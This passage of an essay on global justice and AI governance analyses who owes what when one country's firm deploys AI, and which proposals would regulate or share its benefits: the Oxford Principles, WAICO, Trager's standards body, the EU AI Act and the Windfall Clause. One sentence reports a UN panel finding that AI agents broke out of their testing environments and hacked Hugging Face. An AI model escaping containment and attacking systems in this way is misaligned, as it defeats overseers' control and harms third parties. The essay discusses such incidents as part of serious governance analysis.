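Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, argues that everyone whose actions contribute to a process that produces injustice shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. In the clothing industry, her example, this includes retailers and shoppers. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, often through several layers of contractors, and garment workers typically received a small part of the retail price. Factory managers who have workers beaten are to blame in the ordinary sense. But many owners of small factories can barely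 stay in business, and punishing one of them leaves the pressure on wages in place.

By this reasoning, the firm in A would be partly responsible for the attacks in C, even though criminals carried them out. Software companies that sell insecure products and governments that shelter criminals also contribute.

Young only partly agrees with the cosmopolitans. She writes, "It is not enough to say that the others are human", because she thinks duties of justice arise from social connection. But she agrees with Caney that political institutions do not create these duties and are among the means of fulfilling them. Her account covers people in C who hardly trade, provided that the computer networks they share with A count as a connection, but it does not cover people in Caney's isolated economy.

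### How much each party owes

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh combine several of these ideas by tying responsibility both to benefiting from an unjust system and to having the power to help. They also cite a later book by Young for the view that more powerful participants may bear a larger share of responsibility.

Who should compensate C for its loss of 10 can depend on whether responsibility is based on benefit, power or connection. The three ideas include no rule for weighing them against one another. If responsibility depends on benefit, each country owes C in proportion to what it gains from immediate release. A gains 60 and B gains 10, so A would owe about 8.6 and B about 1.4. If it depends on power, A would owe the full 10, because only a firm in A could have chosen differently. If it depends on connection, software companies elsewhere would also owe part of the 10.

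The philosophers mostly acknowledge that they cannot specify how much is owed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list factors that affect the amount, such as unmet needs, the size of the benefit and what others are doing, but conclude only that everyone has a claim to something significant. Young sees no point in seeking compensation in proportion to each party's contribution, because nobody can trace the contributions. Collins thinks philosophers cannot yet say whether a rich person should give 10% or 20% of their income.

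Collins tries to make the duties more definite by changing what people have a right to. She proposes that everyone has a right to fair consideration from every agent. The agent must work out, on reasonable evidence and without slighting anyone, which permissible measure would do the most good, and then take it, choosing at random if two measures tie. The firm would then have a definite task. But the firm and a hospital in C could both follow this procedure honestly and reach different figures, because they would start from different evidence and views of what matters.

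Kant predicted this disagreement among people of good will who have no common judge. The cosmopolitan replies therefore leave the amounts unsettled, as in meaning (2), but they rule out the conclusion that the firm owes C nothing, however it weighs benefit, power and connection.

### The medicines example

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's thesis rules out immediate release on the firm's own terms, because C would lose. It also rules out the solution that would satisfy Nagel, in which the firm pays C 10 and leaves it no better off than if the system had never existed. Under the thesis, people in C have a claim to benefit even if they supplied nothing and hardly trade. The thesis does not establish that they must get 15. If A kept 45, B had 10 and C had 5, everyone would gain something, and whether those gains were significant would depend on what the units meant in people's lives.

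The argument from birthplace and Caney's principle of equal opportunity go further. If the three countries started equally rich and had equal populations, immediate release would create a gap of 70 between the best- and worst-placed countries, while shared release would create a gap of 20. B could then make the comparative complaint that Nagel rejects, and the firm would have a strong reason to choose shared release.

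The conclusion changes if the countries start from different positions. Suppose their populations are equal, but A begins with 20 while B and C begin with 200. Shared release would leave A with 55, B with 220 and C with 215. Immediate release with a payment of 10 to C would leave A with 70, B with 210 and C with 200. Anyone who gives priority to the worst off should prefer immediate release with the payment, even though the total is smaller and C gains nothing. The birthplace argument would then count against B's complaint, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's thesis would still require some benefit for C.

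Country totals also don't show how benefits are divided among individuals, who are cosmopolitans' main concern. B's 20 might pay for treatment in every district or go to the owners of three private hospitals. If B had 100 million people and C had 1 million, 20 for B would be far less per person than 15 for C. The totals don't show whether anyone in C had a say in how much risk to accept, which matters to fair deployment even if C gains overall.

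## Building the authority before deployment

A company cannot easily give people abroad a say in how much risk they accept. It can consult them, but it chooses whom to ask and what to do with the answers. Some people therefore think nobody should release the most powerful AI systems until an international body exists to set the terms.

This practical view does not depend on Nagel's view, under which fairness gives nobody a reason to build the authority or wait for it. People who want to build the authority first usually assume that those affected by deployment already have claims. They argue that early deployment would violate these claims or make them impossible to satisfy later.

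### The case for building first

Suppose the firm in A releases its medicines system, criminals use it to shut down a hospital in C, and the firm pays the hospital generously. C may be better off overall, but nobody there had a chance to refuse the risk. If having a say in such decisions is part of fairness, and not only a means to good outcomes, no later payment can make up for being denied it.

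Countries also bargain differently before they know which of them will have the successful firm. Suppose A, B and C negotiate when each thinks it is equally likely to be that country. Immediate release offers each an average gain of 20, a third of the total of 60. Shared release offers an average of 23.3 with no risk of a loss, so all three should choose it out of self-interest. Once the firm turns out to be in A, A has a reason to resist shared release, because it would gain 25 less than from immediate release. The early negotiation resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance, except that the countries really don't know their positions and will later learn them.

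Agreement becomes harder well before the winner is certain. Let *p* be a country's chance of hosting the firm, and suppose that if it does not host the firm, it is equally likely to end up in B's position or C's. It expects 60*p* from immediate release and 17.5 + 17.5*p* from shared release, so it prefers shared release only while *p* is below about 41%. At 75%, it would expect 45 from immediate release and about 31 from shared release. The United States has three-quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters and may already be above the 41% threshold, although a share of computing power is not a probability of winning. Countries that do not expect to lead still have good reason to agree.

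The remaining argument is that a later body could not undo some deployments. Published model weights stay public whatever a regulator decides, and dependence can trap people more slowly. Rayner, Heyward and colleagues (2013), in *The Oxford Principles*, describe two such traps in climate engineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the environment to counter global warming. If someone sprayed sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, and stopped after years of continued emissions, temperatures would rise rapidly. Operators could switch off machines that remove carbon dioxide, but they would have an interest in keeping them running because they had spent heavily on them. AI could trap B in both ways. B's hospitals might stop training specialists whose work the firm's system does, and then be unable to manage without it. Companies that had built data centres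 to run the system would also lobby against any rule that left the centres idle.

### Governance before deployment

The Oxford Principles state most clearly the rule that institutions should come before deployment. A group of academics sent them to a British House of Commons committee in 2009, and the committee and then the government endorsed them. Under the five principles, public bodies must regulate climate engineering as a public good, the public must take part in decisions, researchers must disclose their plans and publish all their results, independent bodies must assess the impacts, and nobody may decide on deployment without "robust governance structures already in place".

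Rayner and colleagues stress that the last principle, "Governance before deployment", does not favour deployment, since a governing body could decide against it. The principle also does not require a single global regulator. Rayner and colleagues want people to use existing rules and institutions wherever possible, and Tallberg and colleagues explain how that could work for AI. Lawyers can reinterpret existing law, for example by applying the laws of war to autonomous weapons. States can also add to it, as they did in 2015 by amending the 1968 Vienna road traffic convention to cover autonomous vehicles.

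Under the principle of public participation, the further a technique's effects reach, the more people should be consulted. Burying carbon dioxide under one country probably needs only national or local agreement, whereas spraying particles into the stratosphere probably needs global agreement. By the same reasoning, hospital scheduling software sold only in A needs no global forum, but a system that raises the risk of cyberattack everywhere does. Rayner and colleagues leave open whether offending someone's moral beliefs counts as affecting them. If it does, many more people would have to take part, and decisions would be harder to reach.

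The Oxford Principles also leave open what regulating for everyone's benefit means. It could mean that everyone benefits equally, or that benefits vary but nobody ends up worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement. On the weaker Kaldor-Hicks test, some people may lose if the winners gain enough to compensate them, whether or not they do so. In the medicines example, immediate release passes only the Kaldor-Hicks test, because A's 60 could cover C's loss of 10. Shared release passes both tests, but neither release benefits everyone equally. A regulator could therefore be in place, follow the Principles on their weakest reading, and still approve the immediate release that B and C object to.

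A 2012 *Nature* editorial made a related complaint, that the principles do not prescribe specific actions. Rayner and colleagues reply that no single rule could suit such different techniques, and that abstract principles can still hold people to account. They point out that medicine needs a principle against negligence, although nobody can list in advance everything that counts as negligent. The comparison only partly supports their reply, because courts decide case by case what counts as negligent, and no court does this for climate engineering.

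The philosophers Stephen Gardiner and Augustin Fragnière made a more basic criticism in 2018, arguing that the Oxford Principles are mostly procedural and leave the underlying questions about justice, respect and legitimacy in the background. They proposed the Tollgate Principles as an alternative. In *Beware the Toll dodgers*, Gardiner and Obst defend these as "the price that must be paid" by anyone who claims to be ethically serious about pursuing solar geoengineering, though not as the final word.

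The rule is also harder to apply to AI. Climate engineering was still speculative when the academics wrote their principles, but companies have been selling AI for years. So "before deployment" has to mean before the release of a more dangerous system, and somebody has to decide which one. Harm can also occur before any release. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's Scientific Panel found that a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and, in July 2026, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A body with power only over deployment would have had no authority over those tests.

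### What the current proposals would do

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, 2023) summarises a paper in which Ho and ten colleagues sorted possible institutions by function. One would build scientific consensus, as the UN's Panel now tries to do. A second would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a third would spread access to advanced AI, and a fourth would bring researchers together to make it safer.

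Most governments that want a new body want one that sets standards. In September 2026, leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The United States and China did not sign. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and they ask UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Such an institution could call a meeting about the firm in A, but the signatories do not propose giving it the power to stop the firm.

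Guterres made a similar proposal to the Security Council in November. According to Xinhua, he wants states to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, methods of evaluating and verifying their risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also said that the companies that build these systems must be held accountable, which goes further than proposing a body answerable only to governments. His framework includes independent oversight but no stated power to punish.

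China supports a leading role for the UN and is also building its own organization. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman as saying that no country or company can develop effective solutions alone. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that China's ambassador called at the Security Council for developing countries to have more say and for states to agree soon on a global framework with broad support. He also invited them to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement 29 countries had signed in Shanghai on 16 July.

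Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through that agreement article by article. WAICO is open to every state and deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include coordinating members' rules and technical standards, helping them build AI capacity, and matching those who need AI technology with suppliers. None of the functions he lists involves inspecting companies or punishing anyone. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the leaders' call, so the two are not simply rivals.

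Robert Trager, one of Ho's co-authors, proposes a more forceful plan in *Foreign Affairs* (Trager, 2026). A body would write safety standards for states to adopt into law. The standards could ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluators to test companies' systems, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. The body would certify countries that met the standards and name those that did not, and its members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. The Netherlands, for instance, could refuse to export chip-making machines to a country named as falling short.

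Trager models his proposed body on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. FATF assesses whether governments regulate banks properly but does not inspect the banks itself, and banks then avoid countries on its blacklist. The proposed body would likewise send no inspectors into AI companies, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for inspections. It would rely on data from the firms that supply computing power and on information that leading developers agreed to share.

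Company leaders have also asked for international checks. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI head Sam Altman urged the Security Council to support common standards for measuring AI capabilities. Anthropic head Dario Amodei proposed systems for states to assess the most advanced models.

But Amodei's plan for licensing them would operate only under American law. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes it as modelled on the US aviation regulator. Independent testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four kinds of danger, and the authorities could block a model's release and fine its developer. If A were the United States, the plan would give a public body real power over the firm. C could benefit from that protection but would have no say in how much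 to provide. The article criticises the United States for building its system with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote".

Others want a ban on developing superintelligence. An open letter from October 2025, reprinted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that could significantly outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until the public strongly supported such AI and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, wants countries to begin with bilateral agreements that would prevent and deter its development anywhere. A bill introduced in the British Parliament on 8 September 2026 would outlaw its development in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban.

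Far less has been done to design a body that would distribute AI's benefits. Ho and his colleagues suggested a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership between governments and companies that would give poorer societies access to advanced systems. Ho admits that the Collaborative might have to withhold systems that people could also use to cause harm, and that societies without the infrastructure to use the systems might gain little from access. WAICO has similar aims but no duty to give any country a particular share of the benefits.

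| Proposal | Main function | Strongest power | Over whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call | Standards and verification | Convening states when AI reaches certain capabilities | States that take part |
| Guterres's framework | Common baselines and methods of evaluation | Independent oversight, with no stated penalties | States and, less definitely, companies |
| WAICO | Coordinating rules and widening access | Majority decisions when consensus fails | Member states |
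| Trager's body | Standards and certification | Naming states that fall short, so that members restrict trade with them | States directly, companies through national law |
| Amodei's plan | Licensing | Blocking releases and fining developers | Companies under US law |
| Ban on superintelligence | Prohibition | Outlawing development | Developers everywhere, through national laws and agreements |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Distributing benefits | Granting or refusing access to its systems | Countries that want to use them |

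A global regulator must both check compliance and impose consequences. Only two of the international proposals, Trager's body and an enforced ban, provide for both, and Trager's body would leave most of the enforcement to its members.

### Whether Trager's body would be legitimate

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a standard for judging such bodies in "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions" (2006). For them, an international institution's right to rule includes attaching costs to breaking its rules. They set the standard below full justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions that they can all support. They do not require global democracy, which they think is out of reach for now. Nor do they think it enough that states consent, since many governments do not represent their people and weak ones may have no real choice. Their standard has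 these parts:

- Democratic states that answer to their own citizens must continue to consent to the institution.
- It must not persist in violating basic human rights.
- It must provide benefits that people would not otherwise get, and its legitimacy is in doubt if a clearly better alternative is available.
- Its conduct must not depart grossly from its own procedures and stated goals.
- Outsiders must be able to get reliable information about it, judge whether it meets these conditions, and challenge its goals and the way it answers for its actions.

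Trager's body could win the consent of its democratic members fairly easily, because they would found it by joint declaration and write its standards together. Its effects on other countries are more troubling. FATF has 40 members, but some 200 jurisdictions have committed to its rules, so roughly 160 follow standards on which they do not vote as members. Countries in that position under Trager's body would accept its AI standards mainly to avoid losing access to chips and models. Buchanan and Keohane would not treat such acceptance as proof of legitimacy.

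The ban on violating basic rights would limit the penalties. If members cut off a listed country's hospitals from an AI system they needed to treat patients, people could die because of their government's failure to regulate. The body would need an exemption for such uses.

It does well on comparative benefit, since none of the UN's AI bodies can impose consequences for dangerous conduct. Whether it kept to its stated goals would depend on how it treated the strongest members. If it listed small countries for weak laws but excused the United States or China for worse ones, its certificates would misrepresent where the danger lay.

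Trager points out that laws are public, so anyone could check whether a country had adopted the standards. Outsiders would find it harder to learn whether companies obeyed those laws, because much of the evidence would come from confidential data. The body could publish its reasons for each decision and let independent experts from non-member countries examine the data. If it also exempted essential uses and gave a vote to the countries it judged, it could plausibly meet Buchanan and Keohane's standard.

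### What a safety regulator would leave unfair

A legitimate body may still leave benefits unfairly divided. The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal have proposed three requirements for any theory of what would make global AI governance minimally democratic and fair. The requirements are meant for theorists, but they also help in judging an institution.

They ask theorists to consider democratic values, which entities make decisions, and how those entities decide together. An equal vote for each member of Trager's body would look democratic if one considered only the procedure, but much less so if the members were 40 rich countries making rules for 200.

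Erman and Furendal also hold that fairness concerns how the benefits and burdens of AI are distributed, as well as how AI systems treat individuals, but Trager's standards are about safety. Suppose they required the firm in A to spend 5 on network defences that prevented C's loss of 10. A would then gain 55, B would gain 10, and C would neither gain nor lose. The regulator would have dealt with the complaint about harm that even Nagel accepts, but B's comparative complaint would be almost unchanged.

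B could even end up worse off under this arrangement than if nobody had built the medicines system. If its government could not afford to meet the standards, the body would list B and the firm could no longer sell it the system, but B would still face the added risk of cyberattack. FATF's record makes this a realistic worry. *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026), a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, notes that being on the task force's "grey list" can deter investment and raise the cost of banking, and warns that countries need the means to act on its rules. A fair version of Trager's body would pay for poor countries to comply before it penalised them.

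The last requirement is that governance should extend beyond AI technology. Erman and Furendal argue that justice requires mechanisms within a range of basic institutions. The price B pays for medicines depends on patent law, and how much of the firm's profit reaches the public depends on tax law. An AI regulator would normally control neither, so even an excellent one would not be enough to make deployment fair. Reforming patent law might do more for B than any new AI body.

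### The cost of waiting

Building an institution takes time, and people who need the technology suffer in the meantime. Suppose the figures in the medicines table are annual gains over ten years. Immediate release would be worth 600 in total. If creating a body that could require shared release took two years, the remaining eight years would be worth 560, so the loss from the delay would exceed the gain from better terms. Waiting would produce a larger total only if the delay were shorter than about 1.4 years.

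The countries would not share that loss equally. With a two-year delay, A would get 280 instead of 600, but B would get 160 instead of 100, and C would get 120 instead of losing 100. B would gain from any delay shorter than five years. A government in A therefore could not justify opposing the delay on behalf of the poor, but a patient in B who would die in the first year could still object, because the later gains would go to other people.

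Defenders of building the authority first can reduce the number of such patients by limiting which systems have to wait. The Oxford Principles already vary with the reach of each technique. A supervised system that the firm can withdraw could reach patients while states negotiate over irreversible releases. Miotti says his ban would cover only superintelligence and let other AI development continue. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the open letter, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

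A treaty that delays powerful AI would also need a procedure for ending the delay. Trager thinks states could set up the body he proposes within a few months, and WAICO's agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. By contrast, the open letter sets no end date for its ban and doesn't specify who would judge when scientists agree or the public approves, so the ban could outlast the reasons for it.

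### Capture and despotism

A body strong enough to control AI would be worth capturing. Companies are best placed to capture it because they employ many of the experts and hold most of the evidence. Altman and Amodei were among those who briefed the Security Council on how to govern the industry they lead. According to Magliveras, WAICO may accept money from corporations if its Council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. A regulator is safer if its members are required to fund it, and if it employs its own technical staff and bars them from moving straight to the companies they have overseen.

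States can capture an institution too. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) presents WAICO as China's answer to the call of developing countries. In Prothom Alo's *এআই ‘শাসনব্যবস্থায়’ ভূরাজনীতির টানাপোড়েন*, a former senior UNESCO official sees it as China's attempt to lead the writing of the world's AI rules, and notes that all the founding members belong to China's Belt and Road investment programme. The column adds that countries wishing to join a Western-led AI partnership had to endorse principles that many of them had no chance to help write.

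Voting rules can make capture easier. If all 29 signatories ratified WAICO's agreement, 20 of them could hold a meeting, and 14 votes could carry a decision when consensus failed. If WAICO had only the three members it needs to begin, two could decide for all three. A global regulator's decisions should require support from countries in several regions and at different levels of wealth, so that no country could win a vote with only the backing of countries that depend on it.

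Despotism is a different danger, since a body could be free of outside influence and still abuse its power. Kant feared that a world government would become despotic. How serious the danger is for AI depends on what the body does. A standards body like Trager's would own no powerful AI, and its members could defy it. An institution that built and controlled the most capable systems itself would be far more dangerous, because perhaps nobody could resist it. Enforcing a ban would carry a risk between these two, because it would require surveillance of large computing facilities everywhere, and whoever ran it might gain an advantage over everyone else.

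States can keep these functions apart. One body could write the rules, another could check compliance, and courts could hear appeals. Regulators could be barred from operating the systems they regulate. Members could also keep a right to leave, as WAICO's members can with a year's notice. But every such safeguard has a drawback. For example, a member that can leave may do so just as a rule begins to protect C.

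These dangers should be compared with a world in which some people already have power over others. Philosophers call it domination when one party can interfere with another at will, even if it uses that power kindly. People in B and C are already exposed to decisions by a company that they cannot remove or appeal against. A regulator would improve their situation if it made that power answerable to them, and would worsen it if it gave the same power to fewer people with no means of appeal.

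### When powerful states shape or refuse the body

Plans to build a global authority before deployment would be moot if the leading AI powers refused to join. The policy institute Chatham House thinks enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. The United States hosts many of the largest companies and can regulate them at home. It told the Security Council that it rejected global control, dpa-AFX reports. Although China supports global governance, it cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

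Part of this difficulty is technical. Trager's proposed body would avoid that part by examining national laws and records of computing power, which doesn't require a copy of the weights. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) disputes the common claim that the United States could not tell whether China was keeping to an agreed slowdown. A week earlier, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had called for an international effort to develop tools for checking compliance. The two governments' refusal is also only partial, since they have already made a narrow agreement on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

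Other countries could also begin without the United States and China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr under which India, Japan, Brazil, EU members and others would open their markets only to AI companies that passed safety tests and independent audits. By October more than 30 political leaders had backed the September call. Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join a standards body if their trading partners do.

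This plan has the best chance of working because the leaders would have to weigh their advantage against lost sales, rather than give it up out of fairness. In the medicines example, A gains 25 by choosing immediate release over shared release. A would therefore do better to accept shared release if B and C could together withhold trade worth 30 to A, but not if they could withhold only 15. Small markets with no control over essential supplies have little leverage, so the plan depends on countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea being willing to use theirs for others' benefit as well as their own.

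A powerful state may also join and demand favourable terms in return, such as a permanent veto or standards that its own companies already meet. C might reasonably accept such a bargain for the sake of safety, but it should resist terms that nobody can later change, because they would remove the main advantage of building early. Buchanan and Keohane's requirement that outsiders be able to contest an institution's goals is most valuable here, since a body that begins with unfair rules can improve only if those harmed by the rules can challenge them.

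If A's government refuses every bargain, a strict rule that governance must come before deployment would require the firm to withhold its system indefinitely. Patients in B would then go without the medicines because of a decision by a government they did not elect, even if the firm was willing to release the system on terms that left every country better off.

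## Acting fairly while no authority exists

The firm in country A could choose shared release tomorrow, even if A's government never accepts a global regulator. The firm would then have to decide what counts as fair, which is a lot to leave to a company. People who want to act now have suggested that the terms could come from national laws, promises developers make in advance, or principles developers build into AI systems.

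### Each country regulating for itself

The United States makes the most forceful case for national regulation. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that prosperity "will not be secured by a global regulator", the trade publication MeriTalk reports. He said it would come from sovereign nations that adopt the technology, responsible companies that build it, and free people who do not let fear rule them. He had given fuller reasons in New Delhi that February, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Together, the two speeches suggest this argument:

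1. Countries have different needs, so the rules for AI should be local.
2. A people's own representatives should make the rules it lives under, because it can hold them to account.
3. A global body would be a centralised bureaucracy that no people could vote out, and somebody could use it for tyrannical control.
4. Countries can benefit from AI without such a body. They can buy the best systems available and run them under their own laws while their own companies catch up.
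5. Each state should therefore regulate AI for its own people.

Kratsios did not state the second step explicitly. He told the Council that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and that "You should do the same for your people." Accountability is the best reason he could give for this. He thinks international talks should go no further than sharing good practice, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

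The argument is strong against a distant body with wide powers. Patients in B who disliked a global rule on medical AI would find it much harder to change than a rule their own health minister had made. National legislatures also already exist, so nobody has to wait for them to be set up.

But accountability is also a reason not to leave the decisions to A. Kratsios said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. When Congress decides how much testing those platforms need, it decides for some 750 million people who cannot vote for its members. Anyone who accepts the second step has to take their complaint seriously.

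Kratsios would answer that these users have governments of their own. Yet three weeks before he spoke to the Council, the United States had pressed the G20 countries to avoid new AI rules, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026). The United States can consistently tell other states that they have the right to regulate but would be unwise to use it. But if their governments take that advice, people abroad are less likely to be protected by their own laws.

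Dangers that cross borders without anyone selling anything are a harder problem. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism*, commenting on an earlier speech by Kratsios, objects that he did not explain how sovereignty would protect even the United States from a pandemic that someone abroad started with AI's help. Whatever laws C's parliament passes, criminals elsewhere can still use the firm's system to attack C's hospitals. American officials accept part of this point. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that they are talking to allies about joint responses to certain security threats, which may help C if it is an ally.

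### How far the EU AI Act reaches

The European Union's AI Act is a good test of what one jurisdiction can do about systems made elsewhere. Under Article 2, the Act applies to any company that places an AI system or general-purpose model on the Union's market, wherever the company is based. It also covers providers outside the Union if people in the Union use their system's output. Companies that make the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

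A patient in France therefore has what Kratsios recommends. Her representatives helped make the rules, and an American company has to follow them to sell in Europe, all without a global regulator.

Most countries could not do the same. The European Union can make such demands and expect most companies to stay because its market is so large. Suppose immediate release would give B a benefit of 15 from the medicines and a harm of 5 from the added risk of cyberattack, for a net gain of 10. If B demands terms that cost the firm more than B's business is worth, the firm will stay away. B will then lose the medicines but keep the risk, leaving it with a loss of 5.

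The Act's reach also depends on where a system is sold and used, but danger can spread in other ways. If the firm never offered its system in Europe and criminals elsewhere used it against a hospital in Lyon, the Commission would have little power over the firm. Hospitals in C have even less protection, because the Act defines systemic risk by effects on the Union. They may benefit indirectly when a company finds it cheaper to make one safe version for every market, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect.

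Like the safety standards that Trager proposes, the Act would leave B's comparative complaint almost unchanged.

### Promising to share a windfall

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose that AI companies voluntarily sign a binding agreement to donate part of their profits if these become extraordinarily large. They suggest a threshold of annual pre-tax profits equal to about 1% of the world's economic output. A company would sign the agreement with a separate organisation, the distributor, which would receive the money and use it for the common good. In a talk on the proposal, O'Keefe compares the payments to income tax, because each higher rate applies only to the profits above a certain level.

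The rates below are made up. They assume that world output is $100 trillion and that a company earns $2.5 trillion in a year.

| Part of the year's profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 billion | 0% | 0 |
| From $500 billion to $1 trillion | 1% | $5 billion |
| From $1 trillion to $2 trillion | 20% | $200 billion |
| Last $500 billion | 40% | $200 billion |
| Total | about 16% overall | $405 billion |

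If the distributor divided this equally among the roughly 700 million people in extreme poverty, each would get about $580. But a company that earned $900 billion, far more than any has earned so far, would pay only $4 billion, less than half of 1% of its earnings.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company directors may lawfully sign, even though they must act in the company's interest. A windfall is unlikely, so the promise costs little on average, and it may win goodwill from employees, customers and governments. If the chance of owing $405 billion is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $405 million. If the chance is one in ten, the expected cost is about $40 billion. Companies therefore have the most reason to sign early, before their prospects improve.

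The clause would do little about the medicines. Even if the whole of A's gain of 60 were windfall profit and the firm paid 16% of it, the distributor would get 9.6, which would not quite cover C's loss of 10 and would leave nothing for B. If the firm's profits stayed below the threshold, it would owe almost nothing, however unfair its terms were. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for an extreme concentration of wealth, and they say it is far from sufficient by itself.

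### Other ways to share the benefits

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sets out a wider range of options for both governments and companies. They could share the resources needed to develop AI, such as computing power, data and expertise. They could share access to finished systems. Or they could share money, through cash transfers, company shares or a global fund.

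Sharing resources would do most to make B independent, because its scientists could build their own systems. But chips are of little use to a country without engineers, and wider access to the means of building AI could also help people who want to cause harm. Giving B access to finished systems avoids the cost of development, though price can still be an obstacle. In January 2025 a standard paid ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. A year's subscription came to more than a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries. Dennis and colleagues suggest charging less in poorer places, and OpenAI introduced a plan in India that August for under $5 a month.

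Markets may spread some benefits on their own, which would make deliberate sharing of those benefits redundant. This seems partly true of software, given how cheap subscriptions are. Markets are less likely to spread a drug for a disease that only poor people get, because no company would expect to profit from it.

Dennis and colleagues note that sharing the benefits of AI only with states that comply with safety agreements could encourage states to join them. They also warn that powerful countries could use sharing to press weaker ones into acting against their own interests. The same policy may fit both descriptions. If country A offers country B cheap medicines on condition that B adopts A's safety rules, A's diplomats will call the offer an incentive, while people in B who had no part in writing the rules may call it coercion.

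Developers have adopted little of this in any binding form. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., December 2025) found that AI governance still "lacks systematic mechanisms" for sharing benefits. The best-known promise from a leading company was OpenAI's. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. A restructuring in October 2025 replaced the cap with ordinary shares and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company. That stake may prove very valuable, but the nonprofit will no longer receive everything above a fixed limit.

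Governments have done more, usually with their own exports in mind. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced new finance for developing countries that buy American AI, support for partner countries' own technology companies, and a branch of the Peace Corps that will send technical volunteers to countries that import American AI. These programmes could help B a great deal, but they depend on what the US government wants to sell and to whom.

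### Principles that people with different morals could accept

A developer can also try to make the system itself treat people fairly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) looks for principles that people with different moral views could accept. He argues against trying to identify the correct moral theory and training the system to follow it, because reasonable people disagree about what is valuable, and even someone who had found the truth could not expect to convince everyone else. A powerful system that followed one moral doctrine would impose it on people who reject it.

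People with different moral beliefs might already agree on some principles. Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising candidate because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions each justify them in their own way. Rights against violence have the widest support, but they give no guidance on which problems an AI system should work on. Rights to food and health care give more guidance but have less support.

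Published codes of AI ethics also seem to agree on principles such as fairness and privacy. Gabriel warns against giving this agreement too much weight. A 2019 survey of 84 codes found that companies had written more of them than any other group, and that Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little part in the debate. People who endorse "fairness" may also disagree about whether it covers who benefits from AI or only bias in a system.

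Gabriel also asks what people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. He expects them to want AI that is safe and leaves room for human control. More tentatively, he suggests they might require it to bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. If that principle applied worldwide, no AI system would count as properly aligned until it helped the world's poorest people.

Finally, people could vote on the principles. Gabriel thinks this would add legitimacy because it would show that people had endorsed the principles, not merely that they had reason to. But he leaves open where the vote would take place and whether individuals or states would vote.

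Principles of this kind could help C immediately. If the firm trains its system to refuse to help attack hospitals, that protects hospitals in C as well as in A, without a treaty or an inspector. The firm could also direct the system towards diseases that mainly affect poor countries. But the price B pays for medicines would still depend on the firm and on patent law.

### A goal that nobody would fight over

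Gabriel leaves people to work out the principles. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving most of that work to a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggests that its goal should be whatever humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. His simplest example is Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. The system would make the same kind of inference about everyone, on much harder questions:

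1. It predicts what each living person would want with better information, more thought and more contact with others who were also learning.
2. It looks for strong agreement among these predicted wishes. A strong, clear view held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.
3. It acts on what they agree about, and needs more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to prevent one.
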